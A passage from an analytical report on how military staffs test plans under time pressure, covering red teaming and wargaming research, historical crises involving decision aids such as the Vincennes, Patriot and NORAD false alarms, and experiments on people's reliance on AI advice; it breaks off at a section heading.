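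The time a wargame takes multiplies with the number of plans and enemy options. Playing two plans against two enemy options each, through six events of ten minutes, takes 2 × 2 × 6 × 10 = 240 minutes, which is all the time the brigade has. Playing one plan against one enemy option takes an hour. The shorter game doesn't show which plan is better, or how the chosen one would do against a less likely but more dangerous enemy move.

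Doing all five in full would take more than seven hours, so the brigade has to choose. Gerber explains that a wargame tests a plan against the enemy's actions, while red teaming tests the beliefs behind the plan. If everybody wrongly thinks that tanks cannot ford the river, the officer playing the enemy will not try to ford it, and the plan will succeed in the wargame. A fifty-minute assumptions check could find a flaw like this that four hours of wargaming would miss.

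### Whether organised dissent improves decisions

The experiments mostly concern business problems rather than battles, but their basic findings are encouraging. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled earlier research on devil's advocacy and, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, credit both techniques with better group performance than approaches that rely on expert advice without conflict.

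*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-rising middle managers, who are closer to a military staff than strangers with no planning experience are. It compared groups that worked by consensus, groups that had a devil's advocate and groups that used dialectical inquiry. Both kinds of organised dissent led to significantly better decisions than consensus did, and the study found no difference between the two. Statistical significance means that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the gain's size, so a brigade cannot use the result to estimate the share of errors a red team would catch.

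In the same experiment, managers who had argued accepted their group's decision less readily than those who had worked by consensus. A brigade may lose time later if officers who lost the argument carry out the plan half-heartedly. But groups that had practised their method made better decisions and reached them sooner. A headquarters that runs a premortem before every exercise will need less time for one in a crisis than a headquarters that has never run one.

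Nemeth's research gives less support to using a devil's advocate. In an experiment that began in 1998, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to pay the victim of an injury. They favoured small sums. The messages they thought came from the others were scripted. In some groups everyone agreed. In others one member argued for a large sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, people who had met a sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had met the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own first opinion.

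Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better devil's advocate could match a sincere dissenter. Groups discussed a management problem over eight rounds. Some groups did not know the advocate's real opinion, some knew that the advocate agreed with the majority, and some knew that the advocate believed the arguments. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions, even though the advocate who believed the arguments held the same view and typed the same words. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they cannot change that person's position by argument.

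These results conflict less with those of Schweiger and colleagues than they seem to, because Nemeth counted thoughts and proposed solutions, while the managers' experiment rated decisions. An assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than someone who actually disagrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) tested whether groups of three would keep backing a losing option when they repeatedly divided money between two. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency in groups whose members had preferred different options at the start, which suggests the assigned role is worth having when members already disagree.

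De Dreu and Weingart also cite experiments in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed beforehand. But their own meta-analysis found that teams with more disagreement about their task tended to perform worse. Most of the teams in the meta-analysis were working teams, in which trouble with the task may have caused the disagreement.

As a precaution, a brigade commander can have each section chief write down a preferred plan before anyone speaks, then give the critic's role to someone who actually preferred a different plan from the one being criticised. This takes five minutes. It works only if the chiefs have formed their own views, which is less likely if they have all just read the same polished draft.

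### Groups in a hurry

The officers on a staff can together hold the facts that reveal a flaw in a plan without any one of them seeing the flaw. Suppose everyone in the brigade has seen the reports of tanks near the bridges. Only the engineer knows that the bank eight kilometres to the south is firm enough for pontoons, and only the intelligence officer knows that the enemy has brought pontoons up. Defending at the bridges looks right until the two combine what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and have found that groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows.

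Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, tested how time pressure affects such groups. Groups of three had to choose the better of two cholesterol drugs. Each member knew only some of the facts that favoured the better drug, but all three knew the facts that made the worse one look good. Groups under low time pressure picked the right drug more often than groups under high pressure. Bowman had expected the opposite, because an earlier experiment by Janice Kelly and Steven Karau had found a weak tendency for hurried groups to do better. But Kelly and Karau had asked people to imagine urgency, and even their "hurried" groups reported little pressure.

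During the discussion, some of Bowman's groups could consult sheets marking which facts everyone held and which only one person held. They chose correctly more often than groups working from memory or groups with unmarked sheets. A staff could copy this in almost no extra time by having each section begin the wargame by stating the two or three facts it believes nobody else has. Bowman also mentions an experiment in which groups with a habit of criticism gave more weight to facts that only one person held and solved the problem more often.

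The wider research on time pressure is mixed. Among the studies Bowman reviews, one found that hurried groups dropped their standard decision procedures and made worse decisions as a result, and another found that they deferred more to their leader. But mock juries reached their decisions in much the same way whatever the time limit, and product development teams under pressure did not produce worse products. Karau and Kelly argue that results vary because pressure narrows a group's attention to whatever seems most necessary for finishing the task. Moderate pressure can therefore help by reducing chatter, while severe pressure hurts when something that looked marginal turns out to matter. A military staff's most obvious task is to finish the written order, so when time is short it is easy to overlook an objection that nobody has raised yet.

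### What staffs drop when time is short

Officers often say that challenging the plan is the first thing staffs drop when time runs out. Records from the Army's National Training Center in California give this some support in the case of the planning wargame. Garcia (1993), in *The Requirement for an Abbreviated Military Decision-Making Process in Doctrine*, analysed the trainers' written comments on thirteen battalions and five brigades that fought mock battles there between 1989 and 1992. The staffs always analysed the mission and produced at least one course of action, but they developed more than one only 45 per cent of the time and wargamed only 29 per cent of the time. A quarter of those wargames were effective, so about 7 per cent of the plans were usefully tested.

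One brigade issued its order in two hours, with no wargame and no time for the staff sections to coordinate their parts. Garcia reports that a separate team of observers followed a battalion and its brigade through two missions and concluded that staffs save time by skipping steps rather than by doing each step faster.

Garcia's percentages describe trainers' comments rather than a full count of plans, and the trainers wrote down what struck them instead of using a common form. The figures also do not separate lack of time from lack of skill. Garcia thinks both contributed, since most staffs that did wargame did it poorly. Army surveys from 1988 found somewhat more wargaming, 37 per cent of the time in one training rotation and 60 per cent in another, though one diligent battalion accounted for much of the second figure.

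More recent accounts are similar but contain no counts. King, who watched 34 majors lead their staffs through the process, found that the operations officer usually overpowers the intelligence officer in the wargame, or that the intelligence officer gives in without arguing. Staffs then often skip the comparison of plans. King blames lack of time for some of this, but often the staff is exhausted and wants to finish. Leaders at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana also say wargaming is often overlooked, and warn that rushing it leads to chaos later.

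A teaching story from the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *How to Master Wargaming* (2019) shows how time saved in planning can be lost in battle. To get an order out sooner, a battalion's executive officer wargames only the fight at the objective and leaves out the march to it. The enemy has put troops in front of the obstacle, where the staff had not expected them. The lead company loses tanks on the way, and the artillery has to help it, which delays the smoke screen for the main attack by about forty minutes. The battalion takes its objective, but with heavy losses. The Center wrote the story to make a point, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

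Howry, Goble and Lewis (2021) complain in *Fighting for Time at JRTC* that the MDMP typically takes too long, and every extra hour leaves the battalions less time to plan. This creates pressure to make cuts, which practice partly relieves. One battalion in Garcia's records used more than 55 per cent of the available time for its own planning at the start of its training and 32 per cent in its sixth battle, just within the one-third rule. The figures don't show whether it tested its plans any better.

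The only evidence that haste pushes out red teams, as distinct from wargames, is testimony. Gerber recalls planners under tight deadlines choosing whatever was plausible and least contentious, and names lack of time as one reason for the decline of red teams, along with lack of money and dislike of being challenged. The Army's own exercise reports add little evidence. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) covers four large exercises for corps and division staffs. It lists under-developed branch plans among the staffs' failings, but none of its four top observations concerns red teams. This omission is hard to interpret because the observers may have had few red teams to observe.

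### Warnings that changed nothing

Red teams have also failed under little time pressure. In 2013, Central Command based its plans on the assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Gerber's team challenged both assumptions. The planners accepted that the team might be right but changed little. They had no procedure for writing a contingency plan without an order, and they were not required to show decision-makers the alternatives. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Gerber naturally remembers the warnings that came true. To judge the team's worth, we would also need to know how many of its warnings proved false and how much work they caused.

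*21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* describes a similar case at the US headquarters in Iraq during the later years of the war. A team from Fort Leavenworth told the planners that their courses of action were nearly the same. The planning chief, his superior and the superior's deputy all felt that the work had gone too far to start again, so the team worked on improving the wargame instead. The criticism came too late in the process, and a longer review at that stage would not have changed the decision.

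Combatant commands often spend months on a plan. Appleget, Kline and Burks write that each plan still gets at most one wargame, which tests the commander's preferred course of action against the enemy's most likely one. They attribute this to a lack of time. But a command with months to write a plan chooses how much of that time to spend testing it, and the enemy's speed has little effect on that choice.

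The worked example left this problem out because it assumed that the staff fixed every flaw it caught. If the commander acts on only one valid finding in three, the same figures give a saving of 5 units instead of 15. If each hour of delay loses 2 units, the longest review worth doing drops from 7.5 hours to 2.5. A commander who acts on none of the findings should skip the review, because it only adds delay. Tools that free more time for challenge would not help in that case, since the findings would still be ignored.

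Gerber proposes requiring commanders to hear a red team's findings and planners to explain in writing why they set any of them aside. American intelligence agencies have worked under a comparable rule since 2015, when a revised directive required analysts to state core assumptions and explain why they had rejected credible alternatives. Writing each explanation takes a few minutes. Staffs could learn to write them without thinking, and Gerber cites a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society that found organisations using red teaming "for optics". But the explanations would at least let someone check years later which warnings had been right.

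## Past crises in which commanders relied on decision aids

Accidents and false alarms often leave records that can be checked years later, while planning staffs seldom leave enough to check their warnings. Investigators have used such records to reconstruct several crises in which people relied on a decision aid, a computer system that informs or recommends a person's decision. In one case they could follow events second by second. None of these systems contained a language model, but the crises show how people treated a machine's output when they had minutes to decide and a mistake could kill hundreds.

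### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil airlines shared with Iran's air force. The Airbus flew towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Captain William Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

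The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar to its weapons, recorded mostly accurate data. The recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending an ordinary civilian identification code. Aegis was not designed to distinguish an airliner from a fighter and could not do so.

One piece of equipment did mislead the crew. An operator read an aircraft's identification signal by setting a receiver to the aircraft's distance, but the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator left the setting near Bandar Abbas for almost ninety seconds, so the receiver probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The receiver showed a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced an F-14.

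The crew had several ways to discover the mistake. Their consoles showed the correct altitude, but the large screens in front of the captain could not display it. They had an airline timetable, but the flight was late and did not match it. One officer called out that this might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Eighteen miles to the east, two men on the frigate Sides thought the aircraft was a pilgrim flight. They recalled telling their own tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere.

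Meanwhile, a petty officer on the Vincennes began calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his console showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at the same figures, which were in front of him. He later said of the men reporting to him, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers had meant to fire at twenty miles, but he held off because the aircraft was giving off no fighter radar signals, and fired at ten miles.

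Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Navy medical officers suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit the story of an attacking F-14. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had read out the shrinking distance and others had mistaken it for altitude.

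The reviewers disagreed about how much this error mattered. Crist thought the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because the unidentified aircraft was still approaching, was not answering warnings, and could have attacked from its true altitude. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would not have saved the airliner. Both men were judging their own service's conduct in an ongoing conflict, and neither had the flight recorder.

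*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. According to the paper, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry supports only part of that reading. Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder code, but the crew had to identify it. The adviser trusted a colleague's spoken summary and never looked at the altitude on his own console, so he could not have rejected it.

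### TADMUS and the quick test

Fogarty recommended research on how stress affects the crews of modern warships. When the Pentagon published his findings, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised altered displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy's main research response was the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which began in 1990 and ran for most of the decade. Its psychologists and engineers put naval teams through simulated encounters with ambiguous ships and aircraft, then tested better displays and training.

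One product was a prototype display that drew each aircraft's recent altitude as a line, so crews could see when it was climbing. It also listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat. Morrison, Kelly and Hutchins (1996) reported in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* that crews with the display needed fewer messages to clarify what was happening and spotted more of the important contacts early. They also took more defensive action against real threats, so the extra evidence had not made them hesitant.

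In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it and had leaders give short, regular summaries of the situation. The trained teams performed better under stress. With similar training, the crew of the Sides might have shared their doubts with the Vincennes.

The part of TADMUS most relevant to planning staffs came from Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman. They accepted Gary Klein's finding that experienced people usually act on a situation they recognise, and asked when such people should stop and think. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) proposes a "quick test" of three conditions. An officer should deliberate only if delay is acceptable, an error would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or does not quite fit a familiar pattern. Otherwise, the officer should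 act on the first reading. An officer who does deliberate looks for missing information, conflicting evidence and doubtful assumptions, and repeats the test as time runs down.

Officers practised questioning their assessments with an exercise related to the premortem. The instructor told them that an infallible crystal ball had shown their assessment to be wrong, and they had to explain how the evidence could still look as it did. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations than untrained officers did. The experiments used written or simulated problems, so they do not show how many real mistakes the method would prevent.

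The three conditions closely match the formula in the river brigade's worked example. Each hour of delay does little harm, a flaw would do great harm, and the unfamiliar situation suggests that a flaw is likely. But the quick test leaves out the catch rate. Even when all three conditions hold, an officer can learn nothing from an extra hour because every available report comes from the same mistaken source.

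The test can also be too coarse. By the last minute, Rogers had no time for a discussion, so under the test he should have acted. His adviser still had time for a two-second look at the altitude. Whether there is time to delay depends on how long each check takes, so a crew that rules out deliberation may still have time for a quick check.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Fifteen years later, a US Army Patriot missile crew made the opposite mistake. Early on 23 March 2003, it shot down an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) states that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

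The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. It was actually a Tornado jet, which the Patriot computer had misclassified because of its flight path and because it gave no identification reply. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might fire.

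The battery's crew had almost no way to catch the computer's error. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the pilots did not know about. The battery's computer lacked the second set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air traffic. They asked the aircraft to identify itself, got no reply and fired, as their rules allowed.

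The British board of inquiry criticised the rules, the software criteria, the planning of air routes and the training, which had taught crews to react fast and trust the system. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The shooting is often cited as an example of automation bias, but the crew had few ways to check the classification, and if it had been correct, waiting would have let the missile hit their radar.

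A second Patriot shooting that spring killed the pilot of an American fighter. In a third incident, a US fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated all three. Its full report is classified, and the public summary gives few details of the second shooting except that the computer mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

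The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. Trusting the system worked well for the crews in those engagements.

Patriot's designers and trainers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has no time to examine each track. In 2003, however, there were only nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties. When missiles are this rare, many of a system's warnings can be false even if it identifies almost every aircraft correctly. If the computers had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, they would have raised about four false warnings in addition to nine correct ones, so nearly a third of all missile warnings would have been wrong.

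The board called for more operator control, better identification equipment and better links to other radars. More control would not have been enough, since the crew of the Vincennes already had plenty of it. Operators also lose skills they do not use. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had become worse at keeping track of the aircraft around them because they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years.

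### False warnings of a Soviet attack

The people who watched for nuclear attack on the United States had more help when their computers went wrong. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to command centres at the Pentagon and in Maryland. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about thirty minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take much less.

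*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the cross-checks built into the warning system. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, while radars tracked the missile itself, so a flash of heat that caused a false satellite detection would not cause a false radar detection. The other command posts also received some sensor data directly and could compare it with NORAD's analysis.

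On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live display. In a memo to President Jimmy Carter, passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers recognised the mistake. The display showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such anomalies within sixty seconds, and a conference of commanders judged the warning false in under six minutes.

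Nuclear forces stayed at their normal level of alert, but other forces reacted before the conference ended. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

The next serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles from the Soviet mainland. Later, the Pentagon's display also showed an attack.

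Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the missile warning data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages formatted like real warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the error.

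Ending the alert took much longer than recognising the mistake. Declassified records show that NORAD reported that there was no attack about three minutes after the first false display, but the Strategic Air Command did not stand down until thirty minutes later. The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find it, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD formally ruled out an attack within about four minutes, and the Strategic Air Command ended its alert seventeen minutes after the first display.

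Part of the reason was a rule requiring the duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. After June, the Strategic Air Command changed the rule so that under most conditions the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data. The data had already been available, but the new rule made someone responsible for looking at them, a small but useful example of building a challenge to the warning into the procedure. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

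Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had caught the machine's error before taking any irreversible step. GAO auditors told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators may have been right about those nights, but according to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same faults could have led to worse decisions during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

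The senators also noted "an air of confusion" after officers had judged the data false. They asked whether command posts still searching for the source of stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. This practice probably made the officers quick to spot an error. But Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had written after the November 1979 alarm that complacency about handling false alerts disturbed him.

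### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet lieutenant colonel named Stanislav Petrov was running the shift at a bunker near Moscow that watched for missile launches. Shortly after midnight, the computers that processed satellite data reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the political tension of the time, when the United States was preparing to station new missiles in Europe. Soviet ground radars could not confirm or refute the warning until several minutes after a launch, so Petrov had to make his first report without them.

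Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage rather than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellite system. The radars showed nothing when any missiles would have been within their range. The Soviet government published no inquiry, and later accounts attribute the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

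No one can establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with it. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he told them. His reasoning also depended on the assumption that an American first strike would involve many missiles, but an enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have fired only a few. Still, he did not get this assumption from the satellite system, so a fault in the satellites could not distort it, and it gave him a reason to doubt their warning before any other sensor could check it.

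### RYAN, a slow aid with the same blind spot

Soviet intelligence was also running RYAN, a programme to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear strike, and had years to reach a judgement. The programme, named after the Russian abbreviation for a nuclear missile attack, began in 1981 under Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB. Officers abroad received lists of signs to watch for, such as lights on late in government offices and unusual activity at blood banks.

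The KGB used a computer model to compare the strength of the two superpowers. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence, describes the model and stayed secret until 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. It gave the United States a score of 100, and its operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The scores depended on weights that the KGB had chosen, and on the belief that a weaker Soviet Union would invite attack.

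The officers abroad could have challenged that belief. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later wrote with the historian Christopher Andrew that he and his colleagues did not expect an attack. They still reported the signs on the list because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow found the reports alarming and asked for more. A sign such as a lit window could count as evidence of an attack, but its absence counted little against one.

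Historians and intelligence officials disagree about how much harm this did. The advisory board believed that the Soviet leadership's fear was probably genuine, and criticised American analysts for dismissing it. The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYAN was barely working in 1983 and that Soviet leaders were less frightened than is popularly believed. The evidence is stronger for the programme's design than for its effects. RYAN's operators had all the time they needed, but with more time they received more reports of the kind they had requested.

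### DART and the move to the Gulf

A faster planning tool earned much praise during the deployment against Iraq in 1990–91. The United States had to move hundreds of thousands of troops, with their vehicles and supplies, to Saudi Arabia. Planners kept long lists of what had to travel, from where and by what date, and then checked whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it all in time. With the older computer systems, each round of changes and checks could take days.

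The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) came from a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran with an Air Force laboratory. Planners could edit the lists on a screen, then run a simulation to see whether the revised plan was feasible. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced in hours a plan that would have taken weeks by older methods. They also repeat DARPA's statement that DART alone more than repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI.

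DART sped up checking as well as drafting. If planners sent too much cargo through one port, the simulation could reveal the bottleneck in time for them to try another route. This matches the favourable case in the worked example, where a model shortens the review without lowering the catch rate. It was possible partly because questions about transport feasibility have fairly clear answers. Planners could look up a ship's capacity, for example. DART did not try to predict how an enemy would react to the deployment, which could not be looked up.

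No public inquiry comparable to those on the Vincennes or Patriot has examined DART's contribution. Most of the praise for DART comes from the agency that paid for it and from people close to the work. The praise is also about the planning time saved, which does not measure how much sooner the troops arrived or how many mistakes remained in the plan.

### When a quick check was enough

The Vincennes crew overlooked data that were mostly right, while the Patriot crew acted on a wrong classification. Crews cannot know beforehand which of these errors they are about to make. Telling them to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Airbus, and it could have led to deaths if it had slowed the defence against ballistic missiles.

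In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the error within minutes because they could compare the warning with sensors that the fault had not affected. The Patriot crew had no such independent source available, and RYAN's reports all came from officers who had been asked the same leading question. On the Vincennes, the consoles showed the correct altitude, but nobody in the chain that advised Rogers used it. An independent source helps only if someone has the job of consulting it, as the Strategic Air Command's duty officer did after June 1980.

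The river brigade could check its staff's language model independently by sending a scout to the water's edge or calling the dam's operators. A second model that reads the same intelligence summary would not be an independent check, even if it came from another company. The warning cases also suggest that quick checks depend on long preparation. Officers needed only a minute to compare two displays, but the United States had spent years building the satellites, radars and direct lines that made the comparison possible.

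These few cases are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so we cannot use them to estimate how often people catch a machine's errors. We also cannot learn from them how much harm the checks would have done in a real nuclear attack, because no such attack occurred. All except DART concern warning or air defence, where the question was usually whether an object was a threat. A plan can go wrong in many more ways, and its flaws may not show for days.

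The false missile warnings of June 1980, caused by a faulty chip, were also unusually easy to recognise. The number of incoming missiles on the displays kept changing, different command posts saw different numbers, and the sensors had detected no attack. A language model's mistaken account of where the enemy can cross a river would probably read as well as a correct one, and every section of the staff might receive the same copy. The staff would then lack the first two clues and have to rely on the third, a mismatch with the sensor data.

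## Laboratory experiments on people advised by machines

Experimenters can give people five more minutes, or have them form a view before the computer gives them one, and keep the other conditions the same. The record of a past crisis cannot show what the crew would have done with either change. Most experiments use short tasks and volunteers who lose little by being wrong, so their numerical results do not apply directly to a headquarters. But several have tested changes that a staff could easily make, such as consulting the language model at a different point or not telling it which plan the commander prefers.

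### Advice under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which volunteers prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and players had to find the medicine that fitted the most symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some players saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others answered first and could change their answer after seeing it. The researchers measured overreliance as how often players gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

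In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for twenty minutes, either without timers or with timers prompting them to finish each one within a minute. Among players who saw the advice immediately, overreliance was 41 per cent without timers and 59 per cent with them. Among those who answered before seeing it, overreliance was 36 per cent without timers and 44 per cent with them. The researchers call this second increase marginal.

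The hurried players still did much better with the AI than without it. The best medicine earned one point and the second-best half a point, and they averaged 0.74 with immediate advice and 0.51 with none. Answering before seeing the advice brought the average to 0.76, an increase that could be due to chance, and took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. At these rates, a player would collect about 22 points in twenty minutes with immediate advice and about 17 by answering first. So taking the advice quickly makes sense when there are many small decisions and each mistake does little harm, but a brigade commander chooses one plan and cannot make up for a bad one by choosing the next one faster.

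An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute periods with and without a timer, and people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which may explain why the results in the two conditions were so similar. If military staffs form habits in the same way, a headquarters that approves a model's drafts with little checking during a busy week may continue to do so when it has more time.

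Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affected 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in twenty images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. They assessed half the images under time pressure. Under time pressure, they relied more on the AI's estimate but were no more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, which they did about 7 per cent of the time. When they did so under time pressure, their errors were larger. The AI made the experts more accurate overall and offset some of the harm done by time pressure.

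Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence, while Rosbach and colleagues describe the findings as mixed and cite a study in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. The results may depend on which part of the decision is hurried. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who answered, saw the advice and then had little time to reconsider usually relied on the advice less. One explanation for both results is that hurried people keep the first answer they have, whether it is their own or the machine's.

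### Reading the documents first

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) gave 393 people a task closer to mission analysis than the alien puzzles were, since everything in those puzzles fitted on one screen. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and had to write an essay justifying their decision. They had either ten or thirty minutes; in an early pilot, people without a time limit had taken about twenty. Different groups could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had all the documents, at different times. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging sources, and lost points for mistakes.

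| When the model was available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the model from the start did best when given ten minutes, but people who began alone tended to do better when given thirty. Any single difference in the thirty-minute column could be due to chance, but the reversal between the columns is very unlikely to be.

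People who had the model from the start gained little from the extra twenty minutes. Their essays contained almost no more of their own arguments than the hurried groups' essays did, whereas people who started alone added about two. With thirty minutes, people who had the model throughout could summarise about two of the seven documents from memory, compared with three for people who never had it. They were also worse than that group at judging which sources to trust. This supports Wilcox and Pfaff's objection that officers lose something when software does part of the planning for them. Participants did not seem to notice the loss, since they rated their own thinking about equally in every group.

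The model also helped people who had thirty minutes and consulted it only after working alone. They wrote less one-sided essays than people with the same time who never had it. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added an average of about two arguments in its favour.

These results suggest that an officer with enough time should read the division's order before asking the model about it, and one with about half the usual time should start with the model. A current model would probably supply better arguments than GPT-4o, but they would not help officers remember an order they had not read.

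### Asking for options before choosing

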